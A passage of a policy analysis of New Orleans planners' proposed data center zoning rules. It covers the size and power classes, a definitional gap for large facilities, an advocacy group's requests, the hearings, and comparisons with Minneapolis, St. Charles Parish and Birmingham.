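A developer could still propose a medium data center in parts of New Orleans East, such as near Entergy's gas plant in Michoud, if the site was zoned industrial and far enough from houses. Residents would then have to persuade the council to refuse it. The rules would protect the blocks around Read Boulevard, but people who object to the East getting what other neighborhoods refuse could have the same complaint about a site a few miles away.

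### One floor of a downtown office tower

Suppose a company wants to rent an 18,000-square-foot floor of an office tower in one of the downtown districts on the planners' list and fill it with servers that use 4 megawatts. The proposed rules would class the floor as a small data center. The company would need a review from the utilities, an impact assessment and a council vote. The tower could not contain another data center and would have to be at least 500 feet from residential zoning.

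The council might well then approve it. This company would be better off than in January, when the city's chief zoning official believed that nobody could open a data center unless the ordinance changed. But it would still be worse off than the companies already downtown, if they opened with ordinary permits for office space.

The size limit could exclude some buildings for no obvious reason. A company that wanted all of a 24,000-square-foot floor would be 4,000 square feet over the limit for a small data center, even if its servers used only 2 megawatts. Most downtown districts would not allow a medium data center, but the company could qualify as small by leaving part of the floor to another tenant. A limit on electricity alone would make more sense for existing offices, because the extra space for quiet servers would hardly affect anyone.

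The rules would also burden very small companies. A company that rented out servers in a 500-square-foot room would need a council vote because the servers would be its main business, while a bank next door could have a 2,000-square-foot server room without a vote. DeKalb County's proposal is only slightly less strict for small operators. Under Lawton's 2-megawatt threshold, the company would not need a vote if it were in the right district.

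### The 60-megawatt building that fits no class

A 90,000-square-foot data center that draws 60 megawatts would use too much power to count as small or medium. It would also not count as large, because the planners defined a large data center as one "greater than 100,000 sf and consuming greater than 20 mw". The citywide ban would therefore not clearly apply to it.

A 150,000-square-foot building using 15 megawatts would also fit neither category, because it has too much floor space to be medium and uses too little power to be large. The 60-megawatt building is the more serious problem because it would add about 5 percent to the city's record peak demand, three times as much as the largest medium data center would.

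Such a building is realistic. Meta's Hyperion, as first planned, would have used 2,000 megawatts in 4 million square feet:

2,000,000,000 watts ÷ 4,000,000 square feet = 500 watts per square foot

At 500 watts per square foot, a 90,000-square-foot building would use 45 megawatts, more than twice the limit for a medium data center. The 60-megawatt example is a third denser, at about 667 watts per square foot. The planners' medium class allows 200 watts per square foot at its largest size. The gap is therefore widest for the dense AI data centers that worried people most in January.

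The city would probably still refuse a data center that fits neither the small nor the medium class. The building would meet the general definition of a data center, and the planners' list of allowed uses includes only small and medium ones. If data centers needed a text amendment in January because the ordinance did not list them, this one would need an amendment for the same reason.

A developer could reply that the council had decided which data centers to ban everywhere and had left this one out. That argument might fail, but the city would again depend on an official's interpretation of incomplete wording, the problem Morrell wanted a definition to solve. The planners clearly meant to ban such buildings, since they wrote that their proposal would prohibit any large facility that could harm the surrounding community. Changing "and" to "or" in the definition of a large data center would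 remove the ambiguity.

The planners also need to specify whether their limit on the power a data center may "consume" applies to its average use or its peak. A data center that averages 20 megawatts, at 80 percent of its capacity, can use 25 at its peak. The council should apply the limit to peak use and include the power for cooling.

A developer might also try to divide a large project into several medium ones. The definition of a data center includes a "group of facilities", so the city could treat three 20-megawatt buildings on one campus as a single 60-megawatt data center. That would be harder if three different companies built them 500 feet apart. The council would vote on each one, but the planners proposed no limit on the citywide total.

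### What the Alliance for Affordable Energy asked for

The Alliance sent its position paper on July 16, only five days before the planners published theirs. It recommended eight guidelines for regulating hyperscale data centers and made four requests specifically to the planning commission. The proposal meets those four only in part:

| Request | What the planners proposed |
|---|---|
| Limits on diesel and gas generators on the site | A ban on generating power except for backup, but no limits on backup generators |
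| Rules to reduce noise | A noise estimate and walls around outdoor equipment, but no new decibel limit |
| Protection of city water from microbes | No specific measure |
| Strong enforcement | A new approval for any expansion, but no special penalties |

The first request matters most, because backup generators could run for days after a hurricane.

The request about microbes is less clear. Bacteria can grow in the warm water of cooling systems, but the Alliance did not explain how they would get into the city's supply. A device that stops cooling water from flowing back into the water main would probably remove most of the risk.

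The eight guidelines mainly concern utilities. Besides special electric rates and other customer protections, the Alliance for Affordable Energy wanted no new fossil fuels, an assessment of risks over a project's whole life, and measures to limit harm to public health. The planning commission could not impose most of these through zoning, as the Alliance partly acknowledged, but the City Council could, because it also regulates Entergy New Orleans. The planners' proposal would ban hyperscale data centers. That would make several of the guidelines less urgent within the city, though they would still be useful for a 20-megawatt project.

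The Alliance did not ask the planners to ban every data center. It also did not point out the gap in the definition of large data centers, and its summary of the proposal kept the word "and".

### The summer hearings

The Alliance urged people to attend the commission's hearing on July 28, but few did. Axios reported that the low turnout surprised some attendees because data centers had become a heated political subject. The commission seemed ready to approve the proposal until a procedural problem forced it to move the vote to August 25.

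Low attendance at the hearing is poor evidence that residents had accepted the rules. The hearing had been postponed twice and took place at 1:30 on a Tuesday afternoon, six months after the New Orleans East project ended.

Searches through early December 2026 did not find the result of the August 25 vote, a revised version of the rules or any later action by the council. The July text is the latest version found, but the city may since have acted on it or corrected the definition of a large data center.

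The commission had until October 23 to act, and the council then has 120 days to decide. If the commission approved the proposal on August 25 and the 120 days began then, the council would have until about December 23. If the commission waited until its deadline, the council would have until about February 20, 2027. Either way, permanent rules should be ready before the halt on approvals ends, which will most likely be in mid-2027.

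The council can also rewrite the rules before adopting them. It could delete the medium class, for example, or remove both classes and ban all data centers except accessory ones.

### Rules in other places

Minneapolis had the same disagreement as New Orleans, but its council reached a stricter compromise. On November 12, 2026, the council voted 7-6 to allow new data centers only in existing buildings in two downtown districts and to require a council vote on each one, MPR News reported. The New Orleans proposal would also allow data centers in new buildings and on commercial and industrial land outside downtown.

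Elizabeth Shaffer, a Minneapolis council member, argued that a few small data centers could help fill empty towers. She said that when downtown buildings lose value, homeowners and renters have to make up the lost taxes. Her argument is better than the one the New Orleans planners made, because she explained what residents might gain. It depends on how much a floor of servers raises a building's value, and neither city has published an estimate.

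Shaffer voted against the final measure, which included council approval of each project. Aurin Chowdhury, who saw council approval as the next best thing to a ban, said it would let the council consider what a data center was for, such as AI surveillance. So the people most opposed to data centers supported case-by-case votes in Minneapolis but feared them in New Orleans. Both positions make sense, because a council vote is stricter than automatic approval, which was a real possibility in Minneapolis, but looser than the ban Morrell had promised in New Orleans.

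The Minneapolis rules were not yet final when the council voted. Members said Mayor Jacob Frey opposed case-by-case votes and might veto the measure. Overriding a veto would take nine votes. The council planned to meet again on November 20, the day before the city's moratorium expired. New Orleans has more time, but a council can run short of it even after months of work, as the Minneapolis deadline shows.

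St. Charles Parish, whose council rejected a moratorium in April 2026, has unanimously approved its first data center regulations, according to the Herald-Guide's *Parish Council unanimously approves first data center regulations*.

The parish requires data centers to stay at least 300 feet from residential districts, compared with 500 feet in the New Orleans proposal. But the parish also applies its buffer to schools, day cares, nursing homes and parks. It allows data centers that generate their own everyday power only in heavy industrial districts, while the New Orleans proposal would ban them.

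St. Charles also limits data center noise to 55 decibels. If inspectors measure that at the edge of the 300-foot buffer, equipment could produce about 71 decibels at 50 feet. Under New Orleans's daytime limit of 60 decibels, equipment 500 feet from a home could produce 80 decibels at 50 feet. St. Charles's rule could therefore protect neighbors better from noise, despite its shorter buffer. New Orleans could keep its 500-foot distance and add a lower noise limit.

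Birmingham, Alabama, allows hyperscale data centers but makes approval difficult. Blevins (2026), in *Birmingham adopts strict new data center regulations after hours of public debate*, reported that the city had set 20 requirements for future ones. The New Orleans planners would ban hyperscale data centers, though their definition of hyperscale has a gap, and would let only smaller projects seek approval.

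### Were the critics right about the definition?

Osarumwense Adun and Angelle Bradford Rosenberg of the Sierra Club warned in January that defining data centers in the zoning rules would make it possible to build them. At the time, council members said the ban would likely become permanent, WWNO reported. Six months later, the planners recommended permanently banning only the largest data centers and creating a way to approve the rest, which was closer to what the critics had predicted than to what the council members had.

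They had good evidence for their prediction. Morrell and Jason Hughes sponsored the motion that ordered the study, and it stated that "some uses within the Data Center umbrella could be permitted" with appropriate zoning controls. The council therefore told the planners in writing to consider allowing some data centers while Morrell was telling the public that the council meant to ban them.

But data centers could get in only as conditional uses, and the council could prevent that by removing those uses from the proposal while keeping the definition. Morrell was right that a definition can support a ban. The proposed prohibition on large data centers is an example, although its wording needs fixing.

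The proposed rules could make data centers more or less likely, depending on how the city would have treated them under the old ordinance. If the chief zoning official was right that the old ordinance allowed none, the proposal would allow data centers that the city could previously refuse. If a developer could have called a data center an office and gotten ordinary permits, the proposal would be much stricter, because it requires a utility review, a public process and a council vote.

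The critics' fear is most justified for medium data centers. Small ones were getting into the city anyway, and the planners found little harm in them. A medium data center could use four times as much electricity as a small one and occupy industrial land. If the council refused to approve one, that decision might also be harder to defend in court than a ban, because a developer who had met every written requirement could ask what harm the council had found.

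The council can still keep Morrell's promise by deleting the small and medium rows from the planners' list of allowed uses and banning everything larger than an accessory server room. Alternatively, it could delete only the medium row, which would limit new data centers on industrial land to small ones and still let companies ask to use a floor of an empty office tower.
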